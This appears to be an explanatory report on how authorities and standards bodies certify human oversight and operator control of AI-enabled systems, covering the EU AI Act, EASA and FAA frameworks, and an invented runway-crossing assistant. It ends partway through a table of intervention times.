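# Criteria for Human Readiness and Human Control in Certifying AI-Enabled Systems

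## What it means to certify the human side of an AI-enabled system

Certification is a formal finding by a public authority or accredited body that a product, organisation or person meets stated requirements. An airliner, for example, needs a certificate before it carries passengers. In its broad sense, certification also includes the similar approvals and conformity assessments that cars, medical devices and weapons go through.

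An AI-enabled system is a product or service with at least one function that relies on artificial intelligence, and it includes the interface and the procedures for using it. Its operators are the people who use or supervise it in service, such as pilots, radiologists and drivers of partly automated cars. Certifying the human side means showing that these people can understand the system, supervise it and step in when necessary. Aviation has the longest history of requiring such proof, and much of the vocabulary comes from there.

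### Who applies, who decides and what counts as evidence

EU aviation law defines certification as any form of recognition, after an appropriate assessment, that a product, part, organisation or person complies with the applicable requirements. *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation* (Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues) starts from this definition. It covers both a pilot's licence and an aircraft's type certificate, although they are obtained through separate processes.

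To have an aircraft design certified, the manufacturer applies to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and bears the burden of proof. The agency first sets the certification basis, the list of specifications that the particular design must meet. The manufacturer must then demonstrate full compliance with that basis before the agency issues a certificate, as the European Commission (2019) explained when it amended the rules.

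The certification programme is the working document, and according to EASA's *21.A.11 Scope*, it should match each requirement with a proposed means of compliance, a method the authority accepts for showing that the design meets the requirement. EASA sorts these methods under ten codes: written statements, design reviews, calculations, safety assessments, laboratory tests, ground tests, flight tests, simulation, inspection and equipment qualification. No code is specific to human performance, so evidence about pilots has to be submitted as a simulation, a flight test or an analysis. EASA also publishes ready-made methods, which its *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)* describes as non-binding, so an applicant may meet the same rule another way.

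EASA checks only part of what an applicant submits, concentrating on items where an undetected failure to comply is likely and would do most harm. It judges that likelihood partly by whether the item is "novel" and whether the demonstration of compliance is "complex". A new human-machine interface or crew task can make an item novel, and a requirement that calls for qualitative judgement, typically one with a word like "suitable", can make the demonstration complex. The human side of an AI function will often meet both tests. Where existing specifications do not adequately cover a novel feature, the agency prescribes additional ones to reach an equivalent level of safety. EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications* calls these special conditions.

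### A system ready for people, a person ready to act

"Human readiness" can mean two things, and confusing them leads people to look for the wrong evidence. *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021), a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) standard that grades systems from 1 to 9, uses the phrase to mean a technology's readiness for its intended users. Johns Hopkins APL (2022) describes a US Army technology that lacked this readiness. The developers had analysed the users' tasks incompletely, key functions were hard to use, and nobody had set requirements for carrying the equipment by hand, so its weight was a problem that more training could not have fixed.

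Operator readiness is whether a particular controller is competent, authorised, fit and attentive enough at a particular time to act when needed. It is separate from the quality of the system's design, because an operator can be exhausted when the system is well designed, or rested and expert when the display hides a critical number.

The EU's aviation safety agency approves an aircraft together with an assumption about who will fly it. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019), an aircraft's type certificate includes "operational suitability data", part of which is the minimum training syllabus for its pilots. The agency cannot approve a pilot's condition on a given night, which is left to licensing, duty-time rules and the airline.

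A ready operator does not excuse a poor design, either. In *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), its rule on cockpit equipment, the US Federal Aviation Administration reasoned that even trained, qualified and alert crews make errors, and that flight deck design can affect how often they do so and with what consequences. EASA's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew (25.1302)*, on the matching European rule, likewise concludes that because errors will happen anyway, the design has to help the crew manage them.

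### Oversight on paper and control in fact

The EU AI Act uses "human oversight" to mean monitoring a system and intervening in it. Human control, in the sense that matters for safety, is narrower. It is the operator's actual ability to change or stop what the system does in time to affect the outcome. An organisation can have oversight without control. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this an illusion of human control, in which people carry the responsibility but lack the agency to prevent harm.

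Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Client advisors had the formal authority to change the algorithm's classification, but *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) reports that heavy workloads, limited training and a lack of clear guidance on when to override hindered them, and that managers in some offices discouraged or forbade overrides. An inspector who asked only whether advisors had the authority to override the system would have missed these obstacles.

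*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) offers a way to locate such failures by proposing four conditions for a person to be an effective overseer. The person needs causal power, meaning they can take some action that averts the risk, and epistemic access, meaning they know that the risk is imminent and what to do about it. They also need self-control, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) illustrates with someone who is neither fatigued nor drunk, and fitting intentions, meaning they want to do the job properly.

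The Polish advisors had too little knowledge and, where managers forbade overrides, too little power. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to issue debt notices from 2016 to 2019, failed for a different reason. According to the EDPS, its staff had in theory the power and understanding to override the output, but management set volume targets and many notices went out without proper review. Product tests can establish that a stop control works and that the display shows what the operator needs to know, but they can establish much less about an employer's targets. Any certificate that relies on human control therefore also depends on conditions in the workplace.

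### Why people cannot be certified like components

A laboratory can load a batch of brackets until they crack and use the results to estimate how the next batch will behave. Lanzi and colleagues point out that traditional safety assessment grew out of assurance for parts like these, and that its standard techniques do not transfer well to people. For instance, they consider fault tree analysis, which traces how component failures combine into an accident, unsuitable for analysing human performance because the method copes poorly with dependencies and changing situations.

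Certifying the human side is difficult partly because operators differ. A result from a test pilot may not apply to a typical line pilot. *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation*, an industry paper linked to the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, notes that current guidance lacks detailed criteria for choosing a representative set of pilots. If cockpit certification lacks such criteria, newer fields probably do too.

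The same operator also performs differently from one hour to the next. EASA's *Certification of aircraft and related products, parts and appliances* defines fatigue as a state of reduced mental or physical capability caused by lost sleep, long wakefulness, the body clock or workload. Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to their capacity at the time. A driver who can park in a tight space may not manage it while trying to remember a phone number that a passenger is reading out. A system that passes its trials with a rested operator doing one task may fail when the operator is tired and has several tasks to do.

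Monitoring creates its own problem because a reliable system gives its supervisor very little to do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that designers install automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The monitor may lose situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A driver joining a motorway has it when she sees a van, realises that it is speeding up and expects the gap to close.

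In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. According to the EDPS, US investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time and that Uber did too little to keep her attentive. A certifier cannot infer from one crash how fast attention fades or how this varies between people, but the crash does show that assigning someone to supervise a system does not ensure that they will pay attention.

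Reliance is even harder to define precisely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, as when a driver follows the navigation system down a road despite a sign saying it is closed. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with scores suggested by an AI. Both experienced and inexperienced readers were significantly less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

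The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, a writer relies appropriately on a spelling checker when she accepts its correction of "recieve" but rejects its correction of her surname. An operator who distrusts the system and rejects everything loses its benefit and may override it when it is right. Only trials that contain both correct and incorrect outputs can show whether an operator relies on the system appropriately.

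Even then the result may not last, because an operator who has watched a system be right for six months has less reason to check it than she had on her first day. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests rotating operators to avoid habituation, periodically testing their decisions without the system, and planting simulated anomalies to keep them alert. These precautions are sensible, but the checklist cites no measurements of how far or how quickly operators' reliance on the system changes.

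### What AI adds to older automation

All of this also applies to a conventional autopilot, but a conventional program follows its programmers' instructions and, given stable inputs, performs consistently, even if poorly. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) observes that this consistency made it fairly simple to work out what information operators needed and under what conditions.

Machine learning weakens the assumption that operators can learn a system's failure modes in advance. A neural network can struggle with data only slightly different from its training data, so its errors may appear where neither the designer nor the operator expects them. The National Academies cite a tool for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons the developers discovered only in the field.

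The outputs of AI are also hard to explain. A software analyst can, with effort, trace why a conventional program did something, but *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) says that no amount of theoretical training will let pilots follow an AI's reasoning unless the designers add a layer of explanation. Explanations can also mislead. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Wrong recommendations with simple, easily read explanations significantly lowered the accuracy of their choices.

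Finally, an AI-enabled system's behaviour changes over time. A developer may retrain the model, and the EDPS warns that a change in a system's logic can make the operators' earlier training obsolete. Even if the model stays the same, conditions can change so that the patterns it learned no longer hold, which engineers call drift. In either case, the evidence in the certification file no longer fully describes how the person and the machine work together.

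Greater autonomy changes the operator's task. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes a prototype assistant for remote airport towers that can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. Failing to notice such an action therefore has the same effect as approving it.

### Principle, process duty and criterion

Rule-makers can respond to these difficulties with three kinds of wording, which differ in what they require anyone to prove. The table rewrites the sentence "the operator can override the system" for a hospital pump that uses AI to set drug doses. The pump and the figures are invented.

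| Form | Wording | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The operator can override the system. | Whether the design seems to respect the idea |
| Process duty | The manufacturer documents an override procedure and trains operators to use it. | Whether the document and the training records exist |
| Criterion | A trained intensive-care nurse looking after two patients stops the pump within 20 seconds of a wrong dose appearing on its display, in at least 57 of 60 simulated night-shift trials. | Whether the nurses did it |

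A principle states an aim but not who must achieve it, when or how well. A process duty requires someone to carry out an activity, but an organisation can do so faithfully and still have operators who react too late. A criterion specifies who must do what, under which conditions, how the tester measures it and what result passes, so it is the only one of the three that an operator and system can fail when tested together.

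The EDPS checklist has clear examples of process duties. One item is that the task description explicitly mentions the possibility of overriding the system's decisions. Another is that the organisation measures operators' average reaction time, but the checklist sets no maximum, so any average satisfies the item. An item can also include a number without being a criterion. The checklist suggests auditing a defined share of decision logs, such as 10%, which fixes how many logs the auditors read but not how many errors they may find. The EDPS offers the list for self-assessment and expressly not as a formal test of compliance.

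Some binding rules are more specific than a principle but do not set measurable criteria. The US cockpit rule in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires that crew members trained on the equipment can safely perform all the tasks associated with its intended functions. The controls must be usable in a way "consistent with the urgency, frequency, and duration of their tasks". The rule identifies the operator and the task but gives no time limit or pass rate. If these are set at all, the applicant and the authority have to set them when they agree on the means of compliance.

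There is good reason to leave specific thresholds out of the law, because a general rule can hardly contain one for every product. Twenty seconds might be generous for a drug pump and far too short for a benefits decision, and the EDPS itself wants oversight to fit the context and the level of risk. Somebody still has to set the threshold for each product, and *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* gives an idea of the work involved. Its author judges that sound principles are unlikely to be enough and lists 165 detailed requirements for teams of people and AI.

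A criterion can also be precise but measure the wrong thing. If an alarm sounds in every one of the sixty pump trials, the nurses show that they have causal power, meaning they can reach the stop button in time. A separate trial would have to test whether they would notice a wrong dose without an alarm, at four in the morning, after months of correct doses.

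## Which bodies set human factors criteria and how binding they are

Human factors is the study of how people perform with equipment and procedures. Who sets human factors criteria, such as the 20 seconds a nurse gets to stop a drug pump, depends on what the system is part of, what people use it for and where. The same image-recognition model comes under different rules in a hospital scanner, a car and a missile. The bodies that write those rules range from the European Parliament to volunteer committees of engineers. Only some of their texts on human factors are binding.

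### Finding the rules for a given system

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, covers most industries and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment or deciding who receives public benefits. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs outside assessment.

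Annex I lists the relevant product laws in two sections. Section A includes medical devices, whose makers must follow both the Act and medical device law. Section B includes aircraft, cars and ships' equipment. Most of the Act does not apply directly to these products, but their sectors' own rules are supposed to incorporate its requirements. Systems built solely for military purposes fall outside the Act.

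The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from the Section A list to the Section B list in July 2026, so older compliance guides for factory robots now describe the wrong route. The Omnibus also redefined "safety component" to mean a component that is intended to prevent or reduce danger, or whose failure would endanger people or property. A system meant only to assist users or save time does not have a safety purpose. The supplier of an AI assistant for air traffic controllers might therefore claim to be exempt, but it would still have to explain what happens to the aircraft when the assistant fails.

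The Omnibus postponed the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, and one unit sold before the date exempts later units of the same type and model. A private recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without having to meet the Act's requirements on human oversight. For systems intended for public authorities, the grace period ends on 2 August 2030.

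The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, so the first place to look for human factors criteria is the body that regulates the product. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the Department of Defense sets rules for weapons in its own directives.

### What Article 14 requires of a design

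Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*). Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, can build these measures into the product. It can also specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to put in place.

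Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state, meaning a condition that keeps risk acceptable when normal operation ends.

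An assessor can go through these abilities one at a time, but the article gives no measure for any of them. It sets no maximum time for stopping the system and no share of wrong outputs that overseers must catch. The item on automation bias is the weakest, since a radiologist could pass a written test on the subject and still accept a wrong score from the AI.

The list covers two of the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed, knowledge and the power to act. It leaves out fatigue and motivation, which a product's designer has limited influence over. The software in the Polish job centres already let advisors change a classification, so it would have partly met the item on overrides, regardless of what their managers allowed.

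Paragraph 5 contains the article's only numerical requirement. At least two competent people must separately verify a match from certain remote biometric identification systems before a deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for purposes such as policing and border control.

The European Union has weakened its requirement on operators' knowledge. Article 4 of the Act used to oblige companies to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff, which came close to requiring a result. The Omnibus replaced this with a process duty, under which companies must take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The European Union says the stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones.

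### How the Act reaches aviation

An aircraft manufacturer does not have to show that its design complies with Article 14. Only a few provisions of the Act apply to Section B products. One of them, Article 108, amends the EU's basic aviation regulation to require the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components. The manufacturer then complies with the aviation rules, and the aviation authorities check compliance as before.

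Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026. The Omnibus also added the same instruction to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, on areas such as aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. This matters for human factors because these areas include the rules on training and licensing pilots and controllers.

"Taken into account" is a fairly weak obligation. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must adopt requirements for machinery that ensure the Act's own are "reflected", and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The aviation clauses set no such deadline, and their explanatory recital says that the Commission should respect the technical and regulatory specifics of civil aviation. A future rule on cockpit AI could therefore differ considerably from the wording of Article 14 and still be lawful.

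EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025, in response to the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements. The specifications are meant to apply first to the fields named in Article 108 of the Act and potentially later to the rest of aviation. An NPA is a consultation draft and is not binding. EASA planned a second NPA for 2026 to incorporate the general specifications into the rules for particular fields.

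Alongside the rulemaking, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its technical guidance, the *Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, in June and took comments until 12 August. Earlier issues covered AI that assists or cooperates with people. The new one adds "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. When no human is present, a criterion for operator reaction time cannot be applied.

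### What presumption of conformity gives an applicant

EU product law usually leaves technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to turn a legal requirement into specifications, which experts from industry, research and civil society draft. The Commission then checks the result against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a system that complies with the standard is presumed to conform to the law.

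The European Commission says a harmonised standard shifts the burden of proof, because public authorities have to disprove conformity. The maker of a recruitment tool, for example, can show that it followed the relevant clauses, where it would otherwise have to argue from first principles that its overseers can "correctly interpret" the output. An inspector who disagrees then has to explain why following those clauses was not enough.

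The presumption applies only as far as the standard covers the legal requirement, as the European Commission restated in a draft of its request to the standards bodies. An annex to each standard shows which clause covers which article. Using the standard is voluntary, so a provider may show compliance in another way if it takes on the burden of proving it.

The relevant text for human oversight is prEN 18229-3, a draft from JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published the draft in August 2026 and, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), set a comment deadline of 7 October. DIN's contents list for the draft includes clauses on the reaction timeframe and on testing for automation bias. Older documents may refer to Part 1 of the series, which used to cover human oversight. Spain's AI supervisor,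 AESIA (2025), still does so in its guidance on human oversight, which is intended for use until harmonised standards exist.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets the end of 2026 as the target for the delayed AI standards and allows the two bodies to skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry goes well. If they skip it, they will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A reviewer who objects that a clause lacks a threshold may therefore have to wait until the second edition for a response.

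Publication by CEN and CENELEC does not create the presumption either. iTeh Standards' *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) listed EN 18286, a related standard on quality management, as "Not Harmonized" after the standard had completed its approval vote in June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules, calls it harmonised and says it takes effect on 14 October 2026. An applicant should rely on neither label and check the Official Journal for the standard's reference.

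An international standard does not substitute for a European one. The European Commission asked for a European quality management standard because, it notes, ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, does not match the Act's aims and definitions for quality management. The same caution applies to ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification on the controllability of AI systems, and to ISO/IEC 42105, which DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists as a draft with comments due by February 2026.

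JTC 21 is preparing an overview of how its standards fit together, but StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes this overview as purely informative. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) already has a table matching standards to the EU AI Act's requirements.

None of this directly helps aircraft manufacturers, because the presumption concerns requirements that do not bind them directly. The Omnibus lets machinery makers rely on standards written for the AI Act until machinery has AI standards of its own, but its amendments to aviation law include no similar provision.

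### The FAA's categories

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) offers terminology and guiding principles for later discussions with industry, including the principle of using existing regulations where possible. It creates no new requirements, so the binding US rule on cockpit equipment remains unchanged.

The terminology is still useful because it classifies each automated task by what the pilot must do. "Assistive" automation helps the pilot perform a task. "Supervised" automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it, ready to correct it or take over. "Alternative" automation needs no monitoring while it runs but may not work in all conditions, so the pilot must still be able to do the task. "Autonomous" automation gives the pilot no way to perform the task and must handle every possible condition.

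The evidence needed about pilots depends on the category. A supervised autopilot needs evidence that pilots notice when it goes wrong, while an alternative autopilot needs evidence that pilots who seldom do the task by hand can still do it. The FAA does not say what evidence would be enough. One challenge it lists is developing criteria for assessing whether pilots can monitor and intervene. It also notes that traditional ways of assessing system failures ignore the range of pilot behaviour.

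The two aviation authorities also disagree about terminology. The FAA wants designers to avoid terms such as "teaming" and "assistant" because treating a tool as a person misleads people about what it can do. EASA's categories include "human-AI cooperation and collaboration". A company that seeks approval from both will have to describe the same function in two vocabularies, and it should check that both descriptions assign the same tasks to the pilot.

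SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114, a joint committee of engineers, have been writing an industry standard for North America and Europe, ARP6983/ED-324, which describes a process for developing aviation products that contain machine learning. It mainly covers the engineering of the model, so an applicant who completed all the documentation it requires would still have to collect much of the evidence about pilots and controllers.

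### Cars, medical devices, weapons and ships

Car makers face the most exact rules. WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, writes technical rules that bind the countries applying them. Its Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, generally requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins a manoeuvre to minimise risk. In the United States, which does not take part in the UN system of mutual approvals, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards.

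Medical device rules focus on the process. IEC 62366-1, an international standard on usability engineering, sets out a process for identifying hazardous use errors, designing against them and testing the result with users. The FDA recognises the standard, and its own 2016 guidance recommends testing at least 15 people from each distinct user group but sets no minimum number who must succeed. The FDA wants the manufacturer to examine each serious error and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

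The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing the target area and time limit beforehand, without being able to stop the weapon later. The directive binds the department itself, and it also requires realistic testing and, for certain autonomous weapons, a senior review. It does not specify which level of judgment is appropriate for which weapon.

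The International Maritime Organization (IMO) chose to start with a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships. In its 2025 timetable, the IMO planned to adopt this code in May 2026 and bring a mandatory version into force in January 2032.

HFES has no regulatory power. Its readiness scale (ANSI/HFES 400) and its planned testing standard become binding only when a buyer writes them into a contract or an authority accepts them as evidence.

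The table shows the position in early October 2026, with a date wherever a text is still moving.

| Body | Document | Status | Legal force | Human factors content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, Article 14 | In force; high-risk duties start December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding on providers; reaches aviation through sector rules | Principle, with a list of abilities |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | prEN 18229-3 | Draft; German comment period to 7 October 2026 | Voluntary; presumption of conformity only after an Official Journal reference | Mainly process duties and required functions |
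| ISO/IEC | TS 8200 | Published 2024 | Voluntary | Principles and process |
| ISO/IEC | 42105 | Draft; German comment period ended February 2026 | Voluntary guidance | Process advice |
| EASA | NPA 2025-07 | Proposal of November 2025 | None until adopted | Objectives, mostly without thresholds |
| EASA | Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed August 2026 | Guidance | Objectives, mostly without thresholds |
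| FAA | Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation | Published September 2025 | None of its own | Principles |
| SAE G-34 / EUROCAE WG-114 | ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft in late 2025 | Voluntary; authorities may accept it as a means of compliance | Process duties, mainly for engineering |
| UNECE WP.29 | UN Regulation No. 157 | In force since 2021 | Binding in countries that apply it | Measurable criteria |
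| FDA | Human factors guidance | Published 2016 | Non-binding recommendations | Process duty |
| IEC | 62366-1 | Published 2015, amended 2020 | Voluntary; recognised by the FDA | Process duty |
| HFES | ANSI/HFES 400 | Published 2021 | Voluntary | Process with a graded score |
| US Department of Defense | Directive 3000.09 | Edition of January 2023 | Binding within the department | Principle and process duties |
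| IMO | Code for autonomous ships | Adoption planned for May 2026 | Voluntary at first; mandatory version planned for 2032 | Mainly principles |

### Do the frameworks stop at abstract principles?

Critics of AI governance often complain that it never gets beyond abstract principles. The complaint applies to the FAA's framework, which its foreword presents as an initial step, and to the central phrase of Directive 3000.09. It also applies to most of Article 14, which is binding law, so a company can be fined for breaching a requirement that nobody has quantified.

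A medical device manufacturer that follows IEC 62366-1 must test its product with real users and record their errors. The standard sets no common pass mark, so whether the remaining errors are acceptable is a matter of judgement.

The complaint does not apply to the UN vehicle rules. The regulators who wrote them had an easier job, since Regulation No. 157 deals with one function, used on certain roads and supervised from one seat. National authorities also accept each other's approvals, which gives them a strong reason to want tests that any laboratory can repeat. These advantages probably explain the difference better than the regulators' taking human factors more seriously would.

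General wording is defensible, partly because no single reaction time suits every product. The standard meant to add detail to Article 14, prEN 18229-3, has the same difficulty because it is not specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Technology also changes between editions. EASA's concept paper went from assistance and cooperation to operations without a human present in a single issue, and thresholds written for the earlier systems would have been of little use for the later ones.

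A number in a statute is also slow to correct. In December 2025, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Omnibus proposals were about to go to the European Parliament and the Council. They became law in July 2026, even though legislators regarded the changes as urgent. If the Act had specified a bad reaction time, companies would have had to design to it in the meantime.

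The first argument against general wording is that it caused delay. Providers could not tell from the Act alone how to comply, so they needed standards, and those came late. The European Union gives this lateness as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, by sixteen months for the uses in Annex III.

Vague law also shifts decisions to bodies whose work is less visible to the public. The European Ombudsman has pointed out that CEN and CENELEC will have to make discretionary choices about the appropriate level of safety and fundamental rights protection, as well as technical choices. The Ombudsman was responding to a complaint that the Commission had not required the two bodies to publish the names and interests of JTC 21's members. Deciding how many wrong outputs an overseer may miss partly means deciding how much harm the public should accept, and a standards committee is an odd place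 to make that decision.

The arguments for general wording are much weaker when a threshold applies to only one product. It would be sensible for the law to define the outcome and for a standard to require each provider to set a numerical threshold for its own system, justify it and agree it with the assessor before testing begins.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the provider proposes its own pass mark and has an incentive to choose an easy one. Someone else must be able to recognise a lenient threshold and reject it. For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own conformity, so nobody outside the company can reject the threshold before the system goes on sale. Where an independent body carries out the assessment, the Omnibus defines what it may assess through a list of codes for product laws and AI techniques. The list includes "Agentic AI" but has no code for human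 factors.

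## Deciding what the operator must control and how quickly

The designer has to decide which functions the operator controls before anyone can judge whether the operator's time limit is strict or lenient. An air traffic controller who only receives advice from an AI needs time to judge the advice. If the AI acts by itself, she needs time to notice the action, see that it is wrong and stop it before anyone gets hurt.

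### Authority under EASA's levels

EASA's AI levels draw on a 2000 model by Parasuraman and colleagues, which divides the work a machine can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A system's level depends on how much of this work the AI does and how much authority the operator keeps. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

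The 2024 concept paper defines Levels 1 to 3. EASA (2026) also describes a Level 0 in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The table's examples for Levels 1B to 3A come from EASA, and the other three are invented.

| Level | What the AI does | Operator's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | No direct interaction | Software that sorts stored weather readings |
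| 1A | Improves the information the operator sees | Full | A display that predicts when an arriving aircraft will land |
| 1B | Helps the operator choose between options | Full | A suggested radio frequency that the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the operator's direction | Full | An assistant that configures the aircraft for an approach |
| 2B | Makes some decisions and acts on them while sharing tasks with the operator | Partial | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
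| 3A | Decides and acts by itself, and the operator steps in after an alert | Limited | A fleet of drones whose supervisor can end one drone's flight |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no operator involved | None | A survey drone that flies its route with nobody watching |

At Level 2A the operator can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. At Level 2B she can still intervene in every action, but the AI makes some decisions relatively independently. The division of tasks can also change during the flight. In EASA's example, the AI manages the aircraft's speed during a descent while the pilot manages its attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. The pilot has to know at every moment which tasks are hers, so a Level 2B test has to check that she knows this as well as check her reactions.

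At Level 3A, the operator no longer follows each action, so her reaction time starts when the system alerts her. Even if she reacts to every alert within five seconds, she has no control over a failure that triggers no alert.

EASA assigns one level to the whole AI-based system, the highest it can reach, and tells applicants to choose the higher level if in doubt. The level stays the same throughout operation, even if the AI does less in some phases of flight. EASA also warns applicants against dividing the system into small functions when they classify it, because a function that nobody is supposed to supervise might lead them to assign too high a level.

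### Authority under the FAA's categories

The FAA instead applies its four categories to tasks, since designers automate particular tasks rather than whole aircraft. It accepts that a large task such as navigation may have to be broken into smaller ones before anyone can set requirements for the automation and the pilot.

One airliner can therefore contain all four categories. A display that shows the pilot where to steer is assistive, and an autopilot that she must watch during an approach is supervised. A fuel system that balances the tanks unattended, but that she can also operate by hand, is alternative. Digital engine control is autonomous with respect to metering fuel, because the pilot sets the thrust but has no means of metering the fuel herself. (These examples are illustrations and do not come from the FAA.)

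The FAA's approach is more useful for setting time limits, because a time limit applies to a task. A pilot may have a minute to correct the fuel balance and two seconds to correct a steering error near the ground. One level for the whole system would hide that difference. EASA's single level is meant instead to help determine how much evidence the applicant must produce.

Assessing each task separately can miss the pilot's combined workload, a risk the FAA acknowledges. The pilot has to manage all the automated tasks together and predict what the automation will do early enough to intervene. Ten tasks that are each easy to supervise alone may be too much for one person to supervise at once.

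### An assistant that acts unless the controller vetoes

In a remote tower, the controller sees the runway through cameras and may work far from the airport. The EU-funded HAIKU project developed the prototype tower assistant that may act unless the controller vetoes the action. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, the assistant takes over repetitive tasks while the controller watches for abnormal events, such as an aircraft that fails to leave the runway after landing.

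The prototype sequences arriving and departing aircraft on a single runway. If it proposes a new sequence and the controller does nothing, it implements the change after a short time. Thomas Sheridan's older scale of ten levels of automation includes this arrangement, in which the computer allows the human a "restricted veto time" before it acts.

Suppose a simplified assistant of this kind gives taxiing aircraft permission to cross the runway. It sends each permission to the pilot and the controller's display at the same time, and the permission stands unless the controller cancels it by radio. One day it overlooks an aircraft about to land and permits another to cross. The taxiing aircraft will reach the runway 20 seconds after the permission appears. This assistant and all the figures about it are invented.

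The HAIKU paper places the project's tower assistant at Level 2A, and the FAA would probably call the crossing assistant supervised automation. Both labels are accurate only if the controller can intervene in time. If she often cannot, she lacks the full authority that Level 2A is supposed to give her, even though her veto works as designed.

### Finding the time available

The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, sets out an order of work for designers. DIN's published contents list places the clause on identifying risk scenarios first among three steps, followed by the reaction timeframe and then the selection of oversight measures. Aircraft and tower equipment need not comply with this standard, but the same order suits them.

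A risk scenario describes how the system's behaviour could lead to harm. In the tower, the assistant might give a wrong permission, or a correct one that becomes wrong when the landing aircraft arrives early. It might also freeze after sending a permission, so the display no longer matches what the pilot has heard. In its guidance on describing how a system will be used, EASA likewise asks for scenarios in which the AI does not perform as expected.

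Each scenario has its own reaction timeframe. It should start when the operator could first perceive the problem, which may be well after the AI made its mistake, and end at the last moment when an intervention can still prevent the harm. For the crossing permission, the pilot must have responded before the aircraft reaches the runway. A test that stopped timing when the controller began to speak would leave out the time taken by her message and the pilot's response.

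The controller's intervention consists of five steps:

| Step | Mean time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the permission | 3 s | 1.2 s |
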